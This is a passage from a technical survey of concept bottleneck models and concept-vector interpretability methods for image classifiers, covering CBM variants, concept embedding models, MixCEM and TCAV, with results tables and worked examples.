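The knee dataset has 36,369 images from 4,172 patients, and each image shows one knee at one visit. Koh and colleagues split it by patient, so no one appeared in both the training and test sets. The 10 concepts are ordinal (radiologists grade them in ordered steps), and the label is a severity grade from 0 to 3. Error on the knee task is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and label. The bird task uses CUB, and its error is the percentage of wrong answers.

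| | Knee severity (RMSE) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not increase error, and the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the ordinary network. On the bird task, the bottleneck raised the species error by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. A network that predicted concepts and species side by side, without a bottleneck, had a species error of only 16.2%. The concept labels were therefore useful as extra training data, and the added error came from forcing the species prediction through the concepts.

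The ordinary network has no concept outputs, so Koh and colleagues measured its concept errors by fitting linear probes, which are simple linear models, to its activations after training. On the knee data, they probed several layers, and the best result was a correlation of 0.72 between predicted and true concepts, compared with 0.84 for the CBMs. On the bird data, they probed a single layer, and the probes made about three times as many mistakes as the CBMs. A developer who knows the concepts in advance and has labels for them therefore does better to train on them than to rely on an ordinary network to learn them.

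The knee CBMs also needed less data. With about a quarter of the images, the sequential model matched an ordinary network trained on all of them. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified case in which all relationships are linear and the inputs are normally distributed. As the training set grows, the error beyond unavoidable noise satisfies

$$\frac{\text{excess error of independent CBM}}{\text{excess error of ordinary model}}\le\frac{k/d+r}{1+r},$$

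where $d$ is the number of input values and $r$ is the noise variance of the concepts divided by that of the label. If $k/d=0.1$, the bound is 0.18 when the concepts have a tenth of the label's noise variance ($r=0.1$) and 0.55 when the two are equally noisy ($r=1$). A bottleneck should thus help most when the concepts are few and cleaner than the label. Whether this explains the knee result is doubtful, because two radiologists graded the severity while only one assessed most of the concepts.

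Koh and colleagues also tested how much the models relied on the background. They cut out the birds and pasted each species onto one kind of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for testing. The ordinary network's error rose to 62.7%, while the CBMs' errors were between 48.2% and 49.6%. Several species share each concept, so a concept such as "black wing" appeared against many backgrounds in training and was less tied to any one of them. The CBMs' advantage depends on this sharing, and they still misclassified nearly half of the test images.

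These results date from 2020, and accuracies from later papers are not directly comparable with them, even on the same bird dataset. Park, for example, used the smaller ResNet-18, and none of the resulting CBMs matched the 80.1% accuracy of the 2020 joint model.

### When one number per concept is not enough

A linear label predictor fails when the meaning of one concept depends on another. The standard example is exclusive or (XOR), where the label is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present. A patient's knees are asymmetric, for instance, if exactly one of them has a bone spur. A linear rule with weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and bias $b$ would need

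$$w_1+b>0,\quad w_2+b>0,\quad b<0,\quad w_1+w_2+b<0.$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $w_1+w_2+2b>0$, and adding the last two gives $w_1+w_2+2b<0$, so no such rule exists. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this with pairs of numbers instead of images. A CBM with a linear label predictor reached 51% accuracy with either hard or soft scores, while a network without concept training reached 99%. A linear rule can get three of the four combinations right, but the usual cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives every combination a probability of one half. A small hidden layer in the label predictor would solve the problem with the same two scores, so the failure comes from the linear layer, not from using one number per concept.

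An incomplete concept set is harder to repair. In another of their tests, the concepts record only whether each of three hidden numbers is positive, and the label is whether the first two add up to more than zero. The concepts determine the label when those two numbers have the same sign, but otherwise it depends on which is larger in magnitude, which the concepts don't record. A label predictor given only the signs can therefore be right at most 75% of the time on average. The hard CBM scored 77.8%, which is consistent with that limit given the small test set, while the soft one scored 98.4%. The soft model's extra accuracy must have come from leakage, meaning that its scores also carried information about the size of the numbers.

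With real images, an incomplete set can reduce accuracy in two ways. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* compares a hard CBM with a linear classifier that receives the true concept labels and with an ordinary network:

| Label accuracy | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Hard CBM | 69.6% | 47.9% | 68.2% |
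| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.5% |

For the animals in AwA2, the main problem is that the concepts leave out information. Even with perfect concept predictions, a linear label predictor would be 16 points less accurate than the ordinary network. For the birds, the 22 true concepts would give 84.9% accuracy, so most of the CBM's errors come from predicting the concepts wrongly. With 112 concepts, the correct predictions can outweigh a few mistakes, but with 22, the label predictor can tolerate fewer.

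### Modelling how concepts depend on each other

A standard CBM predicts each concept separately from the image. Suppose a wing is either red or black, but not both, and the encoder gives each colour a probability of 0.5. If a hard CBM samples the two concepts independently, a quarter of its samples will have both colours and another quarter will have neither, so half of its samples are impossible.

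Mistakes about concepts also tend to occur together. If each of 112 concepts were independently wrong in 3.4% of photographs, only about 2% of photographs would have every concept right. When Havasi and colleagues repeated the bird experiment, their independently trained soft model got every concept right in 48% of photographs. They proposed an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts in a fixed order and uses the earlier ones as inputs for the later ones. This raised the share of photographs with every concept right from 68.0% for their hard CBM to 81.4%, and species accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7%. Drawing the concepts one after another makes the model slower. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found it about 15 times slower than an ordinary CBM at prediction time.

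Their alternative, the stochastic CBM (SCBM), treats the concept logits $\eta$ as random quantities with a joint normal distribution,

$$\eta\mid x\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(x),\,\Sigma(x)\big).$$

The vector $\mu(x)$ contains the expected logits, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma(x)$ describes which logits tend to rise and fall together. The model draws a set of logits, turns them into probabilities and draws a 0 or 1 for each concept. Training jointly minimises the concept loss, the label loss and a penalty that discourages unnecessary dependencies between concepts. The network can predict the covariance for each image, or it can use the same covariance for all images, which lets a person inspect how the concepts are related.

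The covariance matters most when someone corrects a concept. If a correction moves the logit of concept $i$ to $\eta_i'$, the expected logit of concept $j$ becomes

$$\mu_j+\frac{\Sigma_{ji}}{\Sigma_{ii}}\,(\eta_i'-\mu_i).$$

Suppose the expected logit for "displaced fragment" is −1, a probability of 0.27. A radiologist confirms a break, which raises the logit for "break" by 3. If the break logit has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 3 with the fragment logit, the expected fragment logit rises by 2.25 to 1.25, a probability of 0.78. In a standard CBM, the fragment logit would stay at −1.

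Before any correction, the gain is small. On CUB, Vandenhirtz and colleagues report 67.7% accuracy for a hard CBM and 69.9% for an SCBM with a covariance for each image. The covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of concepts, from 6,328 distinct entries for 112 concepts to about 398,000 for 892. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes the method easier to adopt by adding the covariance to an existing CBM without retraining it from scratch.

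Park objects that SCBM corrections are only approximate. The radiologist reports that a break is present, but the formula requires a specific logit, which the SCBM finds by solving an optimisation problem. Park's latent class CBM replaces the normal distribution with a set of typical concept profiles. Within each profile the concepts are independent, and the encoder estimates how well each profile fits the image. Suppose the profiles for photographs of faces are "dressed up" and "casual", both equally likely, and that earrings and necklaces each have probability 3/4 in the first and 1/4 in the second. Before any correction, a necklace has probability 1/2. Once a person confirms earrings, Bayes' rule raises the weight of "dressed up" to 3/4, and the probability of a necklace becomes $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14=0.625$. This update is exact and takes only a few multiplications.

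The table gives label accuracy before any correction. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 small photographs, in 10 and 100 categories respectively, with concept labels from CLIP. Park took the autoregressive results from Vandenhirtz and colleagues and ran the other models.

| | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft CBM | 67.5% | 69.6% | 39.3% |
| Hard CBM | 67.3% | 68.8% | 38.0% |
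| Autoregressive CBM | 69.2% | 68.9% | – |
| SCBM, one covariance for all images | 67.7% | 70.1% | 39.8% |
| SCBM, covariance for each image | 69.9% | 70.9% | 38.2% |
| Latent class CBM | 72.4% | 71.5% | 40.0% |

The latent class model leads the best SCBM by 2.5 points on CUB but by only 0.6 and 0.2 on the other two datasets. CUB may suit it unusually well because all birds of a species share the same concept labels, which leaves at most 200 distinct sets of labels in the data. This may also explain why its largest gain from corrections was on CUB, where five corrections raised its accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 87.5% for the SCBM and 76.8% for the hard CBM.

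None of these models can supply information that the concept list lacks. The residual SCBM of October 2026 adds a side channel of 20 unnamed variables that reach the label predictor alongside the concepts. These residual variables and the concept logits share a joint normal distribution, so correcting a concept also updates any residual variable that varies with it. On CUB with 22 concepts, accuracy rose from 49.0% for an SCBM to 68.2% with the side channel, and on AwA2 with nine concepts it rose from 68.4% to 91.8%. With the full concept lists, the gain was less than one point on both datasets.

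A side channel can also make the concepts irrelevant, because the label predictor may learn to rely on the unnamed residual variables. Training therefore includes a loss that penalises wrong labels after all concepts are set to their true values and the residual variables are updated accordingly. Without this loss, correcting any number of concepts on the 22-concept bird task hardly changed the accuracy of a model with 500 residual variables. With the loss, corrections worked about as well as in a model with 20 residual variables. The update still depends on the covariance the model learns between concepts and residual variables. Where that covariance is small, a correction leaves the residual variables almost unchanged, and a person can't correct them directly because nobody knows what they represent.

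## Giving each concept its own vector: concept embedding models

A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept with a vector of $m$ numbers instead of one score. Like a side channel, this gives the label predictor extra numbers, but the CEM assigns all of them to named concepts. Correcting a concept replaces its whole vector. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the CEM mainly for incomplete concept sets.

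### From the image to the concept vectors

The backbone turns the image into a short list of numbers, $h$, which all the concepts share. For each concept $i$, two small layers turn $h$ into two vectors:

$$c_i^+=a(W_i^+h+b_i^+),\qquad c_i^-=a(W_i^-h+b_i^-).$$

For every image, the model computes both a vector $c_i^+$ that represents the concept as present and a vector $c_i^-$ that represents it as absent. Each concept has its own learned weights $W$ and $b$. The function $a$ (a leaky ReLU) keeps positive numbers as they are and shrinks negative ones.

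A scoring function then joins the two vectors end to end and computes the probability that the concept is present:

$$p_i=\sigma\big(w_s\cdot[c_i^+,c_i^-]+b_s\big).$$

All concepts share the weights $w_s$ and $b_s$, which come to 33 numbers when $m=16$. The layers of each concept therefore have to express the evidence for it in a form that one common scorer can use. Finally, the model mixes the two vectors according to the probability:

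$$\hat c_i=p_i\,c_i^+ + (1-p_i)\,c_i^-.$$

This mixture is the per-image concept embedding. The model joins the $k$ mixtures into a list of $k\cdot m$ numbers and passes it to the label predictor, which is a single linear layer in the experiments. With 112 bird concepts and $m=16$, the label predictor takes 1,792 numbers as input and has 358,400 weights for 200 species, compared with 22,400 in an ordinary CBM.

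Take the concept "break" with $m=2$. For one X-ray, suppose the model computes $c^+=(1.0,\,0.2)$, $c^-=(-0.4,\,0.8)$ and $p=0.1$. The mixture is

$$0.1\,(1.0,\,0.2)+0.9\,(-0.4,\,0.8)=(-0.26,\,0.74).$$

If the fracture weights for this concept are $(2,-1)$, the concept contributes $2(-0.26)-0.74=-1.26$ to the fracture logit. If a radiologist sees a break and sets $p$ to 1, the mixture becomes $(1.0,\,0.2)$ and the contribution rises to 1.8. If the other concepts' contributions and the bias add up to zero, the probability of a fracture rises from 0.22 to 0.86.

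With a linear label predictor, the contribution for any value of $p$ is

$$w\cdot\hat c=w\cdot c^-+p\;w\cdot(c^+-c^-),$$

which is $-1.6+3.4p$ for this X-ray. In an ordinary soft CBM with a linear label predictor, the contribution is also a constant plus a weight times $p$, but the two numbers are the same for every image. A CEM computes them anew each time. In another X-ray, $c^+$ might be $(0.4,\,0.6)$, perhaps because the break is a faint one, and the same correction would then give a contribution of only 0.2.

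### Training with random corrections

CEMs use joint training, with a weight $\alpha$ on the concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5 for the bird task and 1 for their other tasks.

The joint loss alone doesn't prepare the vectors for corrections. Let $u$ be the gradient of the label loss with respect to the mixture, which indicates how the mixture should change. The present vector directly receives $p\,u$, and the absent vector receives $(1-p)\,u$. If a break is present but the model gives it a probability of 0.1, nine tenths of the gradient goes to the absent vector. A correction would switch to the present vector, but the label loss trains that vector only weakly on the images where the model most needs correcting.

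RandInt (random intervention) addresses this during training. The model replaces $p$ in the mixture with the true value with probability 0.25, independently for each concept. When it does so and the break is present, the mixture is exactly $c^+$, so the label loss sends feedback only to $c^+$. The concept loss still trains both vectors through the score. With 112 concepts, RandInt replaces $p$ for an average of 28 concepts per image.

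When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues raised the probability of these random corrections, accuracy without corrections fell slightly, and the benefit from corrections levelled off once the probability reached about 0.25. In ordinary CBMs, RandInt made corrections less effective on CelebA, where the concept set is incomplete. The researchers compare this effect to dropout, which randomly removes inputs during training, making the label predictor depend less on any single concept.

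### How much accuracy the vectors add

The experiments use two image datasets and three artificial ones: the XOR and sign tests described earlier, and a third called Dot. Each Dot example is a pair of random arrows in a plane. The two concepts record which side of a fixed line each arrow points to, and the label is whether the arrows' dot product is positive, which means they point in broadly the same direction.

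For CelebA, the researchers took eight attributes of each face and made every combination a class, which gives 256 classes. The models received only six of the attributes as concepts, so even perfect concept scores only narrow a face down to four possible classes. In the table, the ordinary network has the same capacity as the CEM but no concept labels, and the side-channel model has as many numbers in its bottleneck as the CEM.

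| Label accuracy | Ordinary network | Hard CBM | Soft CBM | CBM with side channel | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3% | 51.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Dot | 97.6% | 48.0% | 48.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| CUB | 73.4% | 67.1% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| CelebA | 26.8% | 24.2% | 25.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% |

The paper's main text reports gains of up to 45 points on Dot and 5 points over the ordinary network on CelebA. In the detailed appendix results, shown here, the gains are 49 and 3.8 points.

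Part of the gain on Dot comes from a weak baseline. The dot product is positive 75% of the time when both arrows point to the same side of the line, and negative 75% of the time when they point to opposite sides. A label predictor could therefore reach 75% accuracy by checking whether the two concepts match, but this is the XOR problem again, so a linear predictor performs at chance. A small hidden layer would recover about 25 of the 49 points with the same yes-or-no concepts.

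The CEM solves XOR almost perfectly even though its label predictor is linear and only adds up one contribution from each concept. No such sum could solve XOR if each vector depended only on its own concept, which means the vector for one concept must contain information about the other. The concept set is complete for this task, so the vectors can leak even when no concept is missing.

The side-channel model matches the CEM on three of the four tasks. On CUB it is 6.4 points behind, but its results varied so much between training runs that its 95% confidence interval (64.3% to 77.7%) overlaps the CEM's. So most of the added accuracy seems to come from giving the label predictor more numbers, whether or not they belong to named concepts. The stronger argument for CEMs is that correcting concepts helps them much more than it helps side-channel models.

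The vectors don't need to be long. On CelebA, and on CUB with a quarter of the concepts, accuracy hardly changed when the vectors grew beyond 8 to 16 numbers each. A pass through the training data took less than 10% longer than for an ordinary CBM.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also estimated how much information the bottleneck retains about the input, using mutual information. This amount kept rising during training in CEMs and side-channel models, but tended to fall somewhat in models with one score per concept. This fits the accuracy results, but it also means a CEM's bottleneck restricts very little of the information passing through it. The exact differences between models are uncertain because the estimates depend on how much artificial noise the researchers add, and they add more for longer bottlenecks.

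### Do the vectors represent their concepts?

Concept accuracy measures only the scores, which were similarly accurate in all the models. To assess the vectors, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced the Concept Alignment Score (CAS), which measures whether images with similar vectors for a concept also share its label.

The calculation takes one concept's vectors for all $N$ test images and sorts them into $\rho$ groups of similar vectors. If $C$ is the true concept label and $\Pi$ the group an image belongs to, the homogeneity of the grouping is

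$$h=1-\frac{H(C\mid\Pi)}{H(C)}.$$

The homogeneity is 1 if every group contains only images with the concept or only images without it, and 0 if the proportion of images with the concept is the same in every group. Suppose 50 of 100 X-rays show a break, and two groups of 50 contain 45 and 5 of them. Grouping reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.469, so the homogeneity is 0.531. The CAS averages this value over all concepts and over different numbers of groups, from 2 to $N$ in steps of 50 to save time.

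The scale is misleading because the average includes clusterings with very large numbers of groups. Once $\rho$ exceeds $N/2$, a group contains fewer than two images on average, and a group of one is always homogeneous. For a concept present in half the images, random pairs have a homogeneity of 0.5. Vectors unrelated to such a concept would have a CAS of about 50 out of 100 if the groups were equal in size.

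| CAS | Ordinary network | Hard CBM | Soft CBM | CBM with side channel | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot | 57.3 | 93.4 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 96.0 |
| CUB | 82.1 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 86.1 |
| CelebA | 71.7 | 74.5 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 79.5 |

The score has a more serious problem on CUB, where the concept labels are class-level. A model that groups the photographs perfectly by species would get a CAS of 100 for every concept, even if its vector for "white wings" recorded the species and nothing about wings. The ordinary network, trained without concept labels, scores 82.1, slightly more than the hard and soft CBMs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest this is because many CUB concepts occur only in certain species, so a network trained to recognise species also groups the photographs well by concept.

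The CEM's score of 86.1 on CUB is therefore weak evidence that its vectors represent their concepts. Its four-point lead over the ordinary network could come from concept training or from recognising species better. In the "white wings" space, a photograph's nearest neighbours tended to share its species as well as its wing label. The researchers see this as a useful hierarchy, with images sorted first by concept and then by species, but it also confirms that the wing vector carries information about species.

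Dot is a better test because its label doesn't determine the concepts. On Dot, the ordinary network scores 57.3, close to chance, and the CEM scores 96.0. CelebA is less clear. Each class is a combination of attributes that fixes all six concepts, but no model identified the classes well enough to group faces by them reliably. A proper test on birds would need concept labels for each image.

The same problem affects an experiment with held-out concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a CEM and a side-channel model on 28 of CUB's 112 concepts, then fitted a linear probe to each bottleneck for each of the other 84. The probes were right 94.33% of the time for the CEM and 91.83% for the side-channel model. Both models identified the species correctly about 77% of the time. If a probe inferred concepts only from the predicted species, and was always right when the species was right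 and 80% right when it was wrong, its accuracy would be $0.77+0.23\times0.8=95.4\%$ without detecting the held-out concepts in the image. Since the two models had almost the same species accuracy, the difference between their probe results does suggest that a linear probe can extract this information more easily from the CEM.

### What a user can read

A user of a CEM can read and change the $k$ probabilities, such as 0.1 for "break". If the label predictor is linear, the user can also calculate exactly how much each concept's vector contributed to a label, such as −1.26 for a fracture. But training links the word "break" only to the probability, not to the vector's individual coordinates, such as −0.26 or 0.74, so the user can't find out why the same probability contributes 1.8 in one X-ray and 0.2 in another.

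The hidden part can be large. In the image experiments, $h$ and each concept vector contained 16 numbers. A layer that turns 16 numbers into 16 others can usually be reversed, and so can the leaky ReLU. A single present vector will therefore typically contain all the information in $h$. The vector for "white wings" may hold everything the model has recorded about the photograph, including the beak and the background, which is why nobody can rebuild a CEM's predictions from its scores alone.

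In his 2026 defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no CBM can fully explain its predictions if its concept set is incomplete, whether it leaks or not. This is true of the correct label, which depends on things the concepts leave out. But in a hard CBM with a fixed label predictor, the concept values fully determine the prediction, even when the set is incomplete and the prediction is wrong. A user can see exactly how such a model made its mistake, which a CEM doesn't allow.

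Later designs keep the vectors but change how much of the image can reach the label through them.

### Vectors with a measure of uncertainty

If a bird's tail is outside the frame, a score for "striped tail" near 0 or 1 is misleading. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, represent each concept in an image by a normal distribution instead of a point. The network predicts the centre of this distribution and its variance along each coordinate. Each concept also has two learned anchors, $z^+$ for present and $z^-$ for absent, which are the same for all images. For a point $z$ drawn from the distribution, the probability of the concept is

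$$\sigma\big(a(\lVert z-z^-\rVert-\lVert z-z^+\rVert)\big),$$

where $a$ is a learned positive number. With anchors at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ and $a=2$, the point $(0.5,0)$ is 1.5 from the absent anchor and 0.5 from the present one, which gives a probability of 0.88. The model averages over several such points. Its measure of uncertainty is the geometric mean of the variances, so variances of 0.1 and 0.4 give 0.2. An extra loss term keeps the variances from shrinking to zero.

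This model, ProbCBM, uses sequential training, so the label loss cannot add information to the concept vectors. To correct a concept, a user replaces its distribution with the correct anchor. Unlike a corrected CEM vector, the anchor contains no information about the particular image.

On CUB, ProbCBM reached 71.8% species accuracy, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary CBM and 75.9% for a CEM. A version with points instead of distributions did about as well as ProbCBM, so the distributions are useful mainly for measuring uncertainty. When Kim, Jung and colleagues covered the centre of each photograph with a square, uncertainty rose in a larger share of images for ProbCBM than for the CBM or the CEM. Concept and label predictions were also less accurate for images with higher uncertainty. Measuring uncertainty helps when the training labels are class-level. For example, given a photograph of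 a deer without visible antlers or spots, ProbCBM predicted both features, as its training labels required, but with high uncertainty.

ProbCBM's uncertainty estimates aren't always reliable. Penaloza and colleagues found that in randomly chosen test images, it often assigned low uncertainty to concepts that were hard to see, though they caution that a few examples are weak evidence. ProbCBM also treats errors in different concepts as independent, so unlike the stochastic CBM, it can't use a correction to one concept to update another.

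### Scoring whole combinations

Instead of predicting the concepts first and the label from them, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, score how well an image, a set of concept values and a label fit together. The score is called the energy, and a lower energy means a better fit. Three networks contribute to it:

$$E(x,c,y)=E_{\text{class}}(x,y)+\lambda_c E_{\text{concept}}(x,c)+\lambda_g E_{\text{global}}(c,y).$$

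Energy-based concept bottleneck models assign an energy $E$ to each combination of concept values and label by comparing the image with the label, the image with the concepts, and the concepts with the label. Every concept has a learned present vector and a learned absent vector, and every class has a vector too, all of them the same for every image. The probability of a combination is proportional to $e^{-E}$, so if only two combinations were possible, with energies of 1 and 2, the first would have a probability of 0.73. To make a prediction, the model searches for the combination with the lowest energy. If a person fixes one concept, the search adjusts the others to match.

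Xu and colleagues report the following results, all with the same backbone:

| | CUB species | CUB, all concepts right | CelebA class | CelebA, all concepts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 75.9% | 36.4% | 24.6% | 38.1% |
| CEM | 79.6% | 39.6% | 33.0% | 45.7% |
| Energy-based CBM | 81.2% | 71.3% | 34.3% | 47.8% |

The share of photographs with every concept predicted correctly nearly doubles on CUB but rises by only about two points on CelebA. A likely reason is that CUB's concepts are labeled by species rather than by photograph. Once the search finds the right species, the network that compares concepts with labels can fill in all 112 concepts, including those hidden in the photograph. These values describe the species, and would mislead a user who takes them as observations of the image.

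The label also doesn't depend on the concepts alone, because one network compares it directly with the image. At prediction time, Xu and colleagues give this comparison 100 times the weight of the one between concepts and label. The energies may be on different scales, so the direct route isn't necessarily 100 times as influential, but the weighting is consistent with how the model responds to corrections. When a person corrects some concepts, the other concepts improve more than in a CBM or CEM, but the label improves less. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference in label improvement to the strict bottlenecks of the other two models. This is a reason for caution about the design if a developer wants people to correct diagnoses through concepts.

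### Limiting the image's influence when the image is unusual

A corrected CEM vector still depends on the image, which can reduce the model's accuracy when the image differs from the training data. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added random black and white pixels to test photographs and then corrected every concept. The CEM remained far less accurate than on clean photographs. An ordinary CBM was equally accurate on both, because after full correction its label predictor receives the same zeros and ones. The extra information in the CEM's vectors becomes misleading, and correcting the concepts doesn't remove it, a problem the researchers call leakage poisoning.

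Their alternative, MixCEM, splits each vector into a global part $\bar c_i$, which is the same for all images, and a residual $r_i(x)$ computed from the image. For the present vector this gives

$$c_i^+=\bar c_i^{\,+}+\big(1-H(p_i)\big)\,r_i^+(x),$$

and the absent vector has the same form. The less certain the model is about the concept, the higher the entropy $H(p_i)$ and the smaller the residual's influence. The residual has a weight of 0.92 at a probability of 0.99, 0.53 at 0.9 and zero at 0.5. This relies on the observation that concept predictions tend to be less certain for unusual images. After training, the researchers calibrate the probabilities on separate data so that they reflect the model's real uncertainty better. The mixing of present and absent vectors then works as in a CEM.

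Training adds a loss for wrong labels when the model uses only the global vectors and the true concepts, which forces the global vectors to be useful without the residuals. With a linear label predictor, a global vector has the same effect as an ordinary concept weight because its contribution doesn't vary between images, so only the residual makes a MixCEM more than an ordinary CBM. Training also drops residuals at random, and at test time the model averages 50 predictions made with different residuals dropped.

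On ordinary test images, the researchers found the following label accuracies:

| | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Soft CBM | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| ProbCBM | 68.2% | 60.6% | 85.3% | 67.1% |
| CEM | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| MixCEM | 76.5% | 74.5% | 89.9% | 88.7% |

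MixCEM scores at most 1.4 points below the CEM here. ProbCBM does much worse with few concepts, as one would expect of a model whose label prediction uses little information beyond the concepts.

MixCEM's advantage appears on altered images. With 22 bird concepts and noise in 5% of the pixels, it was 29.7% accurate without corrections, compared with 24.1% for the CEM. Both were above 74% on clean photographs, so MixCEM does little by itself to solve the problem of noise, but it benefits far more from corrections. On noisy images with nine animal concepts, its accuracy after corrections exceeded the CEM's by up to about 48%. It also did better than the CEM on blurred and downsampled images.

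The MixCEM paper proposes a minimum standard: a model that people correct should be at least as accurate as a classifier that sees only the corrected concepts. Of the models that cope with incomplete concept sets, only MixCEM usually met this standard on noisy images. It fell short on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA, where the researchers suspect the concept labels are poor.

MixCEM had mixed results on images of birds pasted onto misleading backgrounds. When the concept set was incomplete and all concepts were corrected, it was over 10 points more accurate than IntCEM, a CEM with an extra loss that trains it to respond well to corrections. But ProbCBM did better than MixCEM with the full concept set and no corrections, probably because ProbCBM's fixed anchors limit how much the background can influence the label.

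MixCEM has more parameters and more settings to tune than a CEM, and it doesn't always recover its full accuracy on altered images when the concept set is incomplete. It also needs someone who can recognise the concepts. If an X-ray is so noisy that the radiologist can't tell whether the bone is broken, they don't know which value to enter, and misleading information can still reach the diagnosis through the residual.

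## Finding concept vectors in an image model that is already trained

The models described so far learn their concepts during training. A developer with a trained network can instead leave its weights unchanged and look for concept directions in its feature space, using example images, phrases or patterns in the feature vectors. These methods return directions even for concepts that the network doesn't represent, so much of the work is checking the results.

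### Directions from example images

Kim and colleagues' concept activation vector (CAV) comes from a linear classifier that uses one layer's internal vectors to separate images with a concept from images without it. The first check is the classifier's accuracy on images held out from training. If the two groups are equal in size and accuracy is near 50%, the CAV hardly separates them.

The choice of counterexamples affects what the direction means. With random images as counterexamples, the direction represents stripes as opposed to everything else. To distinguish stripes from dots, Kim and colleagues use dotted images as the counterexamples and call the result a relative CAV.

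High accuracy shows only that the layer contains information about the concept. To find out whether a label depends on it, Kim and colleagues measure how the label's logit responds to a small step in the concept's direction:

$$S(x)=\nabla h_k(a)\cdot v.$$

Here $a$ is the internal vector of image $x$, $v$ is the CAV scaled to length 1, and $h_k$ is the part of the network that turns $a$ into the logit of class $k$. The gradient $\nabla h_k(a)$ lists how fast the logit changes with each coordinate of $a$. If the gradient is (2, −1) and the CAV is (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1, so a step of 0.1 along the CAV raises the logit by about 0.1.

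Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) summarises this for a whole class with a score, which is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity. A score of 0.9 for "striped" and "zebra" means that a small step towards stripes would raise the zebra logit for 90% of the zebra pictures. The score does not measure the size of the effect. Just before a linear final layer, a single run can only give a score of 0 or 1, because the gradient there is the same for every image.

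Even random pictures produce a direction, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random counterexamples. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, the test removed a misleading result that linked dots to zebras. But with so many runs, even a tiny effect can pass the test. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their average is 0.0045, and an average of 0.52 is highly significant.

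Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could partly check. They trained four networks on photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras with captions such as "cab" written on them, and replaced a different share of the captions with random words for each network. They measured how much each network relied on the picture by testing its accuracy on photographs without captions. For cucumbers, both this accuracy and the TCAV score for the picture rose as more of the captions were random. For cabs, both were high in every network.

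They also examined a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. Its predictions of grade 1 were sensitive to aneurysms that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The match between these two findings is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the aneurysms caused the mistakes.

### How much the direction depends on the examples and the layer

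Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) point out in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that an analyst may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random counterexamples. Their experiments with convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP show the same pattern.

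The TCAV score is often still unstable because the sensitivity for some images is close to zero, where a tiny change in the CAV can flip its sign. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend many runs of moderate size over a single large one. With 2,000 random images, averaging the scores from 20 runs of 100 would reduce the standard deviation by a factor of about 4.5 compared with one run of 100, whereas one run of 2,000 might not reduce it at all.

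One recommendation for getting a stable direction is to use as many counterexamples as possible and replace the classifier with a difference of means, which subtracts the average vector of the counterexamples from the average vector of the concept images. In the accompanying test on tabular data, the difference of means was the most stable choice for a given amount of computing.

Using more counterexamples removes only the randomness from sampling them. The direction the CAV converges to still depends on the concept images. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which CAVs for the same concept, learned from different image collections, had low cosine similarity. A developer should therefore also repeat the procedure with a second set of concept images, preferably from another source.

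The results can also depend on the layer. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, could separate striped from random images with over 96% accuracy in every ResNet-50 layer they tested. In a late layer, stripes appeared to make the labels "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, but earlier layers showed no such effect. In 14% of cases across 16 concepts and six classes, the direction of the effect in at least a quarter of the layers differed from that in the majority. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the layers represent different aspects of a concept, and recommend testing several.

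A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the image. In convolutional layers that keep a separate set of numbers for each part of the image, examples with stripes on the right produce a CAV for stripes on the right. Nicolson and colleagues detect this by measuring the length of the part of the CAV that corresponds to each position. Nearly equal lengths suggest that position doesn't matter.

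### Correlated concepts

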